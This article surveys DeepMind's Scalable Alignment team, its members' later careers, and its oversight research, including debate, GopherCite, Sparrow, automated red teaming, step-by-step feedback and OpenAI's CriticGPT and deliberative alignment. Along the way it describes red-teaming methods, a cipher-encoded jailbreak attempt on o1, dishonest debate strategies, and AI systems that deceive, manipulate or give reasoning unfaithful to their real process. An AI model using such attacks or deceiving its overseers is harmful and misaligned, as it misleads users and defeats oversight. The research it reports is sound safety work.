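# Members and alumni of DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team and their later careers

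## The team at DeepMind and who worked on it, 2019–2023

The Scalable Alignment Team was a research group at DeepMind, Google's London artificial intelligence company. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, led it until he left the company in December 2023. The group worked mainly on large language models, which learn to predict text from large amounts of writing and can then be trained further to answer questions or hold a conversation. Its central problem was how to supervise these models. A model trained on human judgements learns to do what the judges approve of, even when they have missed a mistake. The team looked for ways to remove biases, factual errors and deception that a person reading the output would normally overlook. This work is part of scalable oversight, the field that develops methods for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

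People from the team later went to OpenAI, Anthropic, other parts of Google DeepMind, the UK government and a new nonprofit. The team's central idea, that AI models should criticise their own and each other's work, also reached some of those places. Tracing how it spread requires knowing who was on the team, and for most of the likely members the evidence is indirect.

### Irving's route from OpenAI

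Irving began in computational physics. *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, lists a Stanford doctorate, work on physics and geometry at Otherlab, D. E. Shaw Research, Pixar and Weta Digital (with screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *Up*), and co-leading a theorem-proving project at Google Brain. He joined OpenAI in 2017, he told Reed (2026) in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview on 29 June 2026.

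At OpenAI he led the Reflection Team, one of four safety subteams. In the slides for *Safety at OpenAI*, dated 24 April, Irving (2019) described the team's job as teaching AI systems what people want by asking people questions and getting the answers they would endorse "after reflection".

It started from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For example, if someone asks a model which moon is the largest in the solar system, the model might produce one answer naming Titan and another naming Ganymede, and a person marks the better one. After many such comparisons on a wide range of questions, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones a person would choose. The first model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the first model towards answers that score well.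 Nobody has to read these answers, which makes the method affordable but also lets mistakes spread. Astronomers long thought Titan was the largest moon because their measurements included its thick atmosphere, but Ganymede is slightly larger. If the human raters hold the old belief, the reward model learns to score Titan higher, and training makes the first model give that wrong answer more consistently.

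Irving illustrated the general worry with a graph in his slides. Up to human level, the reward that people assign to an AI system's behaviour tracks the reward it deserves, but beyond that level the two diverge. His remedy was to have AI systems help supervise, and he spent most of the talk on one version of this, debate, which he had proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems take turns addressing a human judge, for perhaps 20 to 100 sentences in all, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful thing. The winner gets 1 point and the loser −1. On the moon question, one system might cite the old measurements in Titan's favour. The other can reply that those included the atmosphere and give the diameters of the two solid bodies, about 5,150 kilometres for Titan and 5,270 for Ganymede. The judge can then decide by comparing two numbers, without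 knowing any astronomy.

Irving's argument that this would work on much harder questions came from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. He modeled the judge as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. A judge who watches two perfect players debate for *n* steps can settle problems at the *n*th level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above P. If the debate can run for a polynomial number of steps, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than P, so on this analogy a weak judge can supervise much stronger systems.

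The analogy requires perfect players, though, and the slides include a good objection to it. Alice claims that there are no black swans, since Bob would have found one if there were, and he has not. Under the rules of the game Alice should win, but Bob's failure is evidence only if he is good at finding swans, which the judge may have no way of knowing. Irving also suspected that debate can align far stronger systems if the judge is above a certain threshold of reasoning and morality, but achieves nothing or ends in disaster if the judge is below it. He thought people were near the threshold, and called the idea mostly an educated guess.

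Irving could test some of this on people. He hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problem. Irving told Reed that one winning strategy for the dishonest side was to make a long, complicated argument that sounded true but contained a flaw neither debater could find, and that the field still had no good solution.

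Testing debate on machines required machines that could use language. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast interview from July 2022, Irving told Filan that he, Christiano and Amodei had worked on safety algorithms as thought experiments and toy mathematical models, and wanted to try them in real language because that is how people talk problems through. He then continued this work at DeepMind. He was at OpenAI in late April 2019, according to the slides, so he moved no earlier than that spring.

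### Two teams and a plan in three parts

By 2022 DeepMind's Technical AGI Safety group had at least two subteams, which Irving and his colleague Rohin Shah described that spring in a post advertising jobs on both. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The Alignment Team generated approaches. It ran many small projects at once and judged by conceptual argument whether a technique could plausibly scale. Irving and Shah admitted that this method, though quick, gave less useful feedback from reality. The Scalable Alignment Team tried to make the most promising approaches work on the strongest models available, so it had fewer projects and needed more engineers.

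The team also wanted cognitive scientists, and did not require them to have experience in machine learning. Irving had already argued at OpenAI that if a safety scheme depends on human judges, as debate does, someone has to study how those judges perform.

Shah and Irving thought the default way to build a useful AI system was to train a model to predict text, then tune it on human judgements. They saw several ways this could go wrong. The judgements could be mistaken. The system could reach an acceptable answer through reasoning that nobody would accept if they saw it. Or it could reason well in the cases people had checked and fail in others. Irving gave Reed a later example of this last problem. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After his colleagues trained it on some poetry, it would write horrible racist poems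 on request, while still avoiding racism in its factual answers.

The plan had a part for each problem. To help human supervisors, the team wanted AI systems to explain themselves, cite evidence and argue against their own answers when those were wrong, and it also wanted advice from experts and the wider public. To deal with hidden reasoning, it wanted explanations that match how the model actually reached its answer. To find failures that ordinary use does not reveal, it proposed red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

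According to DeepMind's post, none of these three parts is enough alone. A system that gives its supervisors helpful explanations that aren't tied to its real reasoning may decide what to do and then make up a justification. Faithful explanations alone aren't enough because a full record of the reasoning might fill terabytes, which no one could read without help. Even with both in place, a supervisor will miss rare failures unless somebody looks for them. Red teaming can't start until there is some way to decide what counts as a failure, which the other two parts are meant to supply.

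Shah and Irving gave debate as the example for the first part. By 2022 they interpreted the idea loosely, as the claim that "agents should critique themselves", and Irving had changed his mind about some of the details. In the original scheme, the judge stayed silent until the end. Irving told Filan he now thought this was clearly wrong, because people need to ask questions and say what they have understood so far. He also said he had not yet built the full system, with long debates over many rounds. He was more confident that models would critique themselves than he was about any particular set of rules for it.

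Irving also acknowledged that his work might speed up the arrival of AGI, because a technique that gets powerful behaviour out of weak human signals makes AI more capable as well as easier to oversee. He thought the risk was worth taking, since he did not see how honest explanations alone could solve the problem if people had no way to cope with their length.

### Who belonged to the team

The team's membership cannot be worked out from the names on its papers. Shah and Irving warn, when introducing their list of these papers, that they involved "extensive collaboration with other teams at DeepMind". The best evidence is therefore a person's own statement about where they worked, followed by a document from the team, then a paper's notes on who did what, and lastly a shared byline.

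Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Scalable Alignment Team. In *Reflections on AISI*, an essay about the UK government institute he joined next, he says he left in December 2023.

Zachary Kenton was first author of *Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 paper that Shah and Irving list first among the Scalable Alignment Team's work, but in his forum profile he calls himself a research scientist "in the Alignment team at DeepMind", which was the other subteam. The profile is undated, but the posts on it include *Discovering Agents*, from 2022. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Irving as the last author of *Alignment of Language Agents*. According to *Zac Kenton*, a page from his former research group at Oxford, OATML, Kenton joined DeepMind's AGI safety team after a postdoc with the Oxford group in 2018–2019. He could have worked in Irving's group before the two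 subteams took their 2022 form, but there is no evidence that he did.

For most of the others, the best evidence is the contribution notes in their papers, and those in the Sparrow paper are the most detailed. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists Amelia (Mia) Glaese and Nat McAleese as technical leads, and Maja Trębacz and John Aslanides as equal contributors with them. McAleese also supervised the project with Irving and Lisa Anne Hendricks. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that quotes a source for each answer. All four worked on it too, again with McAleese and Irving as supervisors. dblp also lists McAleese and Aslanides on another 2022 paper with Irving. People who build and run two of a team's main projects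 in a row were very probably on the team, so it is reasonable to treat these four as its core, though this is still an inference. McAleese and Trębacz, at least, may have joined fairly late, since both co-wrote a July 2021 paper by a different DeepMind group, the Open Ended Learning Team.

It is less clear whether Jacob Menick, Vladimir Mikulik and Francis Song were members of the team. All three did central work on GopherCite. Menick, who was also at University College London, was accountable for its outcome; Mikulik and McAleese proposed its method of quoting; Song developed much of the machinery for reinforcement learning. But the Sparrow paper only thanks them and doesn't list them as authors. They may have been team members who had moved to other projects by then, or colleagues from elsewhere in DeepMind who joined only for GopherCite.

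Jonathan Uesato had ties to both groups, and it is unclear which subteam he belonged to. His main contribution to Sparrow was analyzing its social biases, and in the same year he wrote a paper with Shah and Kenton on systems that learn the wrong goal from correct instructions.

Laura Weidinger probably belonged to neither. She helped design Sparrow's data collection, but Glaese and colleagues also credit her under "Sociotechnical" for work that included curating the rules the chatbot had to follow. She may have been on Ethics and Society, which would fit her role and which Shah and Irving name among the teams they worked closely with.

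Ethan Perez was first author of the team's paper on red teaming, probably as an intern. The evidence for Jonah Brown-Cohen's membership is the weakest. ML Anthology's publication list for *Irving, Geoffrey* includes one paper Brown-Cohen wrote with Irving, on a more efficient form of debate, from a 2024 conference. Its list for *Kenton, Zachary* includes a paper on scalable oversight that Brown-Cohen wrote with Kenton and Shah the same year. The debate paper first came out in November 2023, shortly before Irving left DeepMind, so Brown-Cohen may have worked with the team in its last months, but co-writing a paper does not establish that he was ever a member.

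The dates in the table are those the evidence supports, and for most people they cover known work, not a full period of employment.

| Name | Role and likely membership | Approximate dates | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Team lead; certain | About 2019 to December 2023 | Own statements: Irving; *Reflections on AISI* |
| Nat McAleese | Technical lead on Sparrow, supervisor on both projects; very probable | 2022, perhaps from late 2021 | Contribution notes: Glaese and colleagues; Menick and colleagues |
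| Amelia (Mia) Glaese | Technical lead on Sparrow; very probable | 2022 | Contribution notes: Glaese and colleagues |
| John Aslanides | Reward models and training infrastructure; very probable | 2022 | Contribution notes: Glaese and colleagues; Menick and colleagues |
| Maja Trębacz | Model design and reward models; very probable | 2022, perhaps from late 2021 | Contribution notes: Glaese and colleagues; Menick and colleagues |
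| Jacob Menick | Accountable for GopherCite; unsettled | 2022 | Contribution notes: Menick and colleagues |
| Vladimir Mikulik | Quoting method and reward model for GopherCite; unsettled | 2021–2022 | Contribution notes: Menick and colleagues |
| Francis Song | Reinforcement learning for GopherCite; unsettled | 2022 | Contribution notes: Menick and colleagues |
| Jonathan Uesato | Bias analysis for Sparrow; unsettled | 2022 | Contribution notes: Glaese and colleagues |
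| Zachary Kenton | Research scientist on the Alignment Team; collaborator | At DeepMind from about 2019; Alignment Team around 2022 | Own statement: Kenton |
| Laura Weidinger | Sociotechnical research and rules; probably a collaborator from another team | 2021–2022 | Contribution notes: Glaese and colleagues |
| Ethan Perez | First author on red teaming; probably an intern | Up to early 2022 | Authorship: Filan |
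| Jonah Brown-Cohen | Co-author on debate; membership not shown | Late 2023 (conference paper 2024) | Shared authorship: ML Anthology |

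## What the members built together, 2021–2022

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues argued that an AI system that only writes text can still do harm. Most earlier writing on AI safety had considered systems that act in the physical world on someone's behalf, such as cleaning robots, and text-only systems had seemed to have little power to hurt anyone. The researchers worried mainly about misspecification, where a designer wants one thing but trains the system for another. The mistake can lie in the training data, in the training procedure, or in what the designer asks of the system in situations unlike those it trained on. Such a system may exploit loopholes in its objective, or deceive and manipulate the people it talks to. If sufficiently intelligent, it might even persuade them to give it control of physical equipment. They still thought text was a sensible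 place to start, since a system confined to text is easier to control and may be able to explain itself. But researchers had so far tried debate and similar schemes only on toy problems.

That December, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation and deliberate misuse, and marked each risk as already observed or only anticipated. It left out dangers that depend on capabilities several years away. Weidinger led the 23 authors, who included Uesato, Glaese, Kenton and Irving. Sparrow's developers soon drew on the list when they chose their chatbot's rules.

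### Searching for failures

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write questions that test which risks a particular chatbot has. Testers had mostly written such questions by hand, which is slow and finds only the problems they think to look for. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but still had to withdraw it after users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

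Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers also used Gopher as the attacker. They gave it the words "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and had it continue the list until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them all. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive remarks in conversation, then scored the answers and flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

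The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and its success rate rose above 40%. However, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. A developer who wants to find many different faults therefore also needs the more varied questions, even though fewer of them succeed.

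All of this depends on the classifier, which can be wrong. People read and discard any harmless reply it flags, but nobody looks again at an offensive reply it passes, so the fault may reach users. Irving told Filan that the method could therefore tolerate a classifier that raises many false alarms, provided it misses little, and that developers could set it to flag anything faintly suspicious. Suppose it flags 50,000 of the half-million replies and only 10,000 of those are offensive. People then have to read five replies to find each bad one, but they can skip the other 450,000. A classifier that flags everything saves no work, however, and a more sensitive setting will not help with a kind of harm the classifier never learned to recognise. As Perez and colleagues point out, a hate speech detector will not catch misinformation.

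For some harms they could use a simple text search instead. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and in one case the chatbot gave out a hospital's number as its own. Some faults were easy to trace to the training text. A joke the chatbot often told about a dyslexic man appeared there 546 times, so a developer could remove it before training the next model.

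Outsiders can use the same method to attack a company's chatbot, and they need only one success. The company's main advantage is that it can search first, with full access to the model and no limit on the number of questions. Perez, who was also at New York University, led the research, and Irving supervised it. Song, Aslanides, Glaese and McAleese helped build the reinforcement learning code. Later that year Perez co-authored Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), which released a dataset of 38,961 attacks.

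### Evidence and rules

False statements are usually harder for readers to recognise than insults, so in March 2022 Menick and colleagues tried to make a model's factual claims easier to check. Their system, GopherCite, sends the user's question to Google Search, reads pages from the results, and writes an answer followed by the title of a page and a passage from it. The software only lets the model quote text that appears word for word on the page, so it cannot make up the quote. Irving built a prototype of this constraint, and Mikulik and Menick developed it. For example, when asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from, GopherCite answered western Asia and quoted a page on the history of goats that names the wild bezoar ibex of that region.

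Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer can meet one criterion without meeting the other. When someone asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. It supported this with a quote from a page saying the same thing, but the answer doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside.

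Since no suitable training data existed, the researchers showed Gopher a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Raters picked out the good ones, and about 5,000 of these became the first training set. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They used this model for reinforcement learning and to choose among finished answers. GopherCite could write up to 64 answers and return the one with the highest score.

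With this selection, the best version gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 83.5% for reference answers written by people. On questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, its score was 67%. The tests were small, with 115 and 121 questions, and the researchers had filtered the Reddit set in a way that favoured questions with a clear, documented answer.

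GopherCite was more reliable when it could decline to answer. It returned "I don't know" if even its best answer scored below a chosen threshold on the reward model. When the researchers set the threshold so that it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of good answers among those attempts rose to about 90% on the factual set and 80% on the Reddit set. Whether it is acceptable to leave the other 30% unanswered depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to users.

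But a supported answer may still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. Menick and his co-authors attributed this partly to the requirement to quote. Hardly any web pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a truthful answer has nothing to cite. A source can also be wrong, or the system can quote one study and ignore several that contradict it. To counter such selective quoting, they suggested a second model that looks for evidence against the answer, as in debate. Irving had wanted GopherCite partly to support debate. He told Filan that a debate has to end in facts the judge can check, and that too few facts are already known to everybody.

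Menick, Trębacz and Mikulik shared first authorship. Trębacz connected the system to the search engine and did much of the work of testing it.

GopherCite answered single questions but could not handle follow-ups. In September 2022, Glaese and colleagues presented Sparrow, which could hold a conversation. They built it on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which was smaller than the Gopher model used for GopherCite. Sparrow wrote its own search queries and displayed the evidence it found beside its replies.

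Sparrow also had 23 rules to follow, including not to make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. The researchers tested whether separate rules worked better than simply asking raters if a reply was harmful. Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.37 for a single general rule about harm. Separate rules also let the researchers ask each tester to make Sparrow break a particular rule. This produced examples of violations, such as giving financial advice, that testers with a general instruction seldom tried to elicit.

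These conversations trained a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule. A separate preference reward model was trained on raters' choices of the best of several replies. Both guided the reinforcement learning, which also used hostile questions generated by the method of Perez and his co-authors. When Sparrow was in use, it drafted eight replies for each turn, four with search evidence and four without, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score from the two reward models.

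That score is the product of two numbers. The first rises from 0 to 1 as the preference score rises, and is 0.5 for a reply with an average preference score. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. When there are many rules, one very low probability reduces this mean only modestly. If a reply has a 0.99 probability of following each of 22 rules but only a 0.01 probability of following the 23rd, the mean is still about 0.81. If its preference score is one point above average, the first number is 0.73 and the product is 0.59. A reply with an average preference score and a 0.99 probability of following each of the 23 rules gets only 0.50 (0.5 × 0.99), so the reply that almost certainly breaks a rule scores higher.

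In tests, when Sparrow gave evidence with a reply, raters judged the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. Testers who tried to make it break a specific rule succeeded in 8% of their conversations. After training, Sparrow was much better at following most of the rules, but not those on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and microaggressions. The researchers had collected less data on these, partly to protect the raters from upsetting material. They also suspected that search results made some bad replies look convincing, and that the people choosing the best reply often did not know the rules and so rewarded violations by accident.

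Rules for single replies also can't prevent a bias that appears only across many replies. Sparrow's replies might never include the claim that women make poor scientists, yet rarely include a woman when someone asks about notable scientists. Training made this kind of bias somewhat worse. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias and 1 means a stereotyped answer every time, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

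Trębacz and McAleese led the work on the preference reward model, and Glaese and McAleese led the work on the rule reward model. They and their colleagues saw conversation as practice for a form of supervision in which people and models would discuss whether a piece of AI behaviour was acceptable. One of their own exchanges shows why this might help, since the people who had written the rules needed several turns to judge one short reply from Sparrow. A user had asked Sparrow to help find a boyfriend, someone "kind and caring, like you", and Sparrow had replied in part that it was clearly not a male. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another corrected this, and the first agreed that the conversation was fine. Then someone else noticed that Sparrow hadn't needed to mention its own gender at all.

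### Right answers from wrong steps

Raters of GopherCite and Sparrow judged finished replies. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (November 2022) studied the effect of judging the reasoning too. They used GSM8K, a collection of math word problems for schoolchildren, to compare process-based feedback, which rewards a model for each correct step, with outcome-based feedback, which rewards it only for the final answer.

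In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20 over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday, and is closed on the other two days. He sells 65 in total, so he misses his target by 55. A model that had learned from final answers alone subtracted each day's sales from 120 and got 55, which is correct. But it then calculated 120 − 55 = 65, took 65 to be the number of crates sold, and subtracted that from 120 to get 55 again. The two mistakes cancel out, so the solution gets full marks under outcome-based feedback. Someone checking each step would stop at the first mistake, and a pupil trying to learn from the solution would be confused.

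The researchers trained some models to imitate complete solutions written by people, a process-based method. They had other models generate many solutions, then trained them on the ones that reached the right answer, an outcome-based method. For each test question, a model generated 96 solutions, and the researchers took either the most common answer or one selected using a reward model. In the table, reasoning error means the share of solutions with at least one wrong step, counting only solutions that reached the correct final answer.

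| Training | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

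The two kinds of training produce nearly the same share of correct final answers, and outcome-based training takes far less human work because nobody has to write out the solutions. But without a reward model, about one in five of the correct answers from outcome-based training rested on a faulty step, compared with about one in nine for imitation.

The reward model in the table was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer. Surprisingly, its judgements matched people's marks for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Training on outcomes had therefore produced something close to process-based feedback. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer. They warn that the result may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer.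 In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. A chatbot that manipulates its users, for example, may get higher satisfaction ratings.

The best system cut final-answer error from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning error among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. Two different systems held the previous records, so these are not improvements over a single earlier model. The 3.4% figure is uncertain, since it drops to zero if a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, and doubles to 6.8% if one rater is enough. Even so, the gap between 3.4% and the 19.8% in the table is hard to attribute to noise.

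Uesato, Nate Kushman and Ramana Kumar shared first authorship, and Song and Irving were among their co-authors. They recommended outcome-based feedback where the result can be measured reliably and completely, and process-based feedback elsewhere. But people can mark only the steps they understand, so they would need help on harder problems. Debate was one kind of help the researchers had in mind.

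### The capabilities objection

The reward model that reduced errors in the reasoning also produced more correct answers than any earlier system on the same test. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might see that as a reason not to do the research. Filan had raised that objection with Irving in July 2022, a few months before the mathematics paper came out.

Irving replied, "I mostly just agree that that is a relevant worry." He said his case for the work had to be about relative speed. As AI systems become stronger, people's understanding of what the systems are doing and why has to keep pace, and he thought better oversight could help.

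Irving was right if the methods improve oversight more than they speed up AI, and none of the 2022 papers measures that. They report how often answers were supported or reasoning was sound, but not how much sooner the methods might lead to more powerful systems. Irving gave no estimate either.

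## Moves to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022–2026

In 2024 at least five people from the DeepMind papers were working at OpenAI, and all five worked on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's credits for the model list Francis Song among the "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, Nat McAleese among the core contributors, and Maja Trębacz and Mia Glaese as contributors. Glaese also helped lead the project and its safety work. Jonathan Uesato worked on tests for dangerous abilities. The credits are undated, but OpenAI (2024) updated its o1 safety report on 5 December of that year.

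The worry Filan had raised with Irving applies directly to this work. OpenAI credits Song and McAleese under reasoning research, not safety, so two people who had worked on oversight at DeepMind were now helping to make a leading model better at solving problems. Song had also co-written the mathematics paper on judging reasoning step by step, though the credits don't show whether OpenAI used its methods.

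Jacob Menick left DeepMind earlier, in May 2022, and joined OpenAI that September, according to The Org's *Jacob Menick*, a third-party career profile. This probably explains why the Sparrow paper, which came out the same month he joined OpenAI, thanks him but doesn't list him as an author. At OpenAI he led the project to build the small model GPT-4o mini and co-led the first stage of training for the larger GPT-4o. In February 2025 he joined the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Fortune (2026) covered a series of departures from the start-up in January 2026 and noted that young AI companies struggle to match the cash their larger rivals pay. Menick's profile is undated, so it is unclear whether he stayed.

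For Song and McAleese, the o1 credits are the latest evidence of where they worked. McAleese's present employer is unconfirmed.

### CriticGPT

McAleese and Trębacz also continued the DeepMind team's work on oversight. In June 2024 they and their colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer and comments on the faults it finds. The paper came from OpenAI's superalignment team. Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024) had reported in May that OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned.

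In one example, a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique quotes that line and says someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. For instance, a file in "/safedir-old" would pass.

To train a critic to do this, the researchers needed code with known bugs. Otherwise a person comparing two critiques might not know whether an obscure complaint was right, or might not notice that both had missed the worst bug. So they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

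The same contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it left out anything serious, and whether it raised trivial or imaginary problems. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings and used it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse.

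A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. The researchers managed this trade-off with a search procedure that runs after training. In the first round, the procedure makes the critic quote a passage of the answer and comment on it, generates four versions, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. In each of the next three rounds, the critic adds another comment to each of the two kept critiques, again in four versions, and the procedure keeps the best two. From the resulting 28 critiques, it returns the one with the highest reward model score after adding a fixed bonus for every passage quoted.

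Suppose one critique makes two comments and scores 2.0, while another makes five and scores 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the bonus to 0.3 changes the totals to 2.6 and 2.9 and puts the longer one first. A developer can therefore make the critic more or less thorough by changing the bonus, without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate set of human ratings for each.

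Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The human reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than the models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the humans' shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. The test favored CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on planted bugs.

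The result for naturally occurring bugs is harder to interpret. The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), an announcement by McAleese and Trębacz, gives the same figure for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. Both could be true, but the announcement attributes the figure partly to CriticGPT's lower rate of trivial and invented complaints. That can't explain a preference over human critiques, which contained fewer of both than CriticGPT's did. The 63% is therefore better evidence that the training improved on ChatGPT than that the critic beat people. The test also used only bugs that a human rater had already caught, so it left out the natural mistakes that people miss.

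In another experiment, the researchers looked for those mistakes by running the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

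That gap probably overstates how much a critique helps the person reading it, because the critic also chose which answers to send back. If it chose the weaker ones, a reviewer without its comments would also have marked down more than 6% of them. Some reviewers may also have believed a false complaint, which OpenAI acknowledges happens. The critic's selection of answers hardly matters to someone cleaning up a training set, since choosing which answers to recheck is a large part of the job.

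The researchers also had contractors write critiques starting from CriticGPT's draft. The contractors often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than critiques people wrote alone. Raters preferred the joint critiques to unassisted human ones more than 60% of the time.

CriticGPT is close to the DeepMind team's idea of models that criticise themselves, since it and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model. But the critic comments only once, and no second system replies as it would in a debate. If one system in a debate claimed a bug that did not exist, its opponent could demand an input that makes the program fail, and the judge could run the program on that input. With CriticGPT, the contractor has to work out alone whether the reported bug is real. McAleese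 and colleagues themselves suggested that a single round of criticism might be much weaker than debate.

They also did not test whether critics lead to better models. The test was too expensive because it would have required training one model on ratings from people with critics and another on ratings from people without them. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but noted that a critic with consistent biases could make the data worse. OpenAI nevertheless said it was starting to bring similar critics into its rating process.

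The code in these experiments was short, and the critic never had to look through several files. According to an undated profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Trębacz is now a member of technical staff at OpenAI, where her work includes automatic review systems for coding agents. The experiments' limits matter more in this later work, because a coding agent can edit many files and run commands, often faster than a person can follow. An automatic reviewer therefore has to catch problems that people don't have time to look for.

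### Rules that the model learns

Glaese helped give the chatbot Sparrow its 23 rules, but Sparrow was trained on them only indirectly, through a reward model's scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a later method that teaches a model the text of its rules. Glaese is listed last among the paper's 15 authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher.

The developers begin with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They give it a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and it writes out its reasoning, referring to the policy, before it answers. A reward model that is also given the policy discards the poor examples. The developers then delete the policy text from the remaining examples and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Without that text, the model has to learn both what the policy says and how to apply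 it. The developers then use the same reward model for reinforcement learning. Nobody has to write or label the answers. OpenAI describes the procedure as a mix of process- and outcome-based supervision, the two approaches that Uesato and Song had compared at DeepMind.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks o1 how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find the owner. The user writes the request in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and tells o1 not to print the decoded text. o1 decodes the request in its written reasoning, refers to the policy on helping people break the law, concludes that the cipher is a trick, and refuses.

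According to OpenAI, o1 did better than GPT-4o at both resisting such tricks and answering harmless requests. Improving on both is a real advance, because a developer can easily make a model safer by having it refuse more often. These are OpenAI's own results, though some of the tests were public.

That reasoning may not be why o1 refused. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a blog post mostly favourable to the method, objects that the written reasoning is an intermediate step between the model's true reasoning and its action. For the same reason, DeepMind's 2022 plan had called for explanations that match how a model reached its answer.

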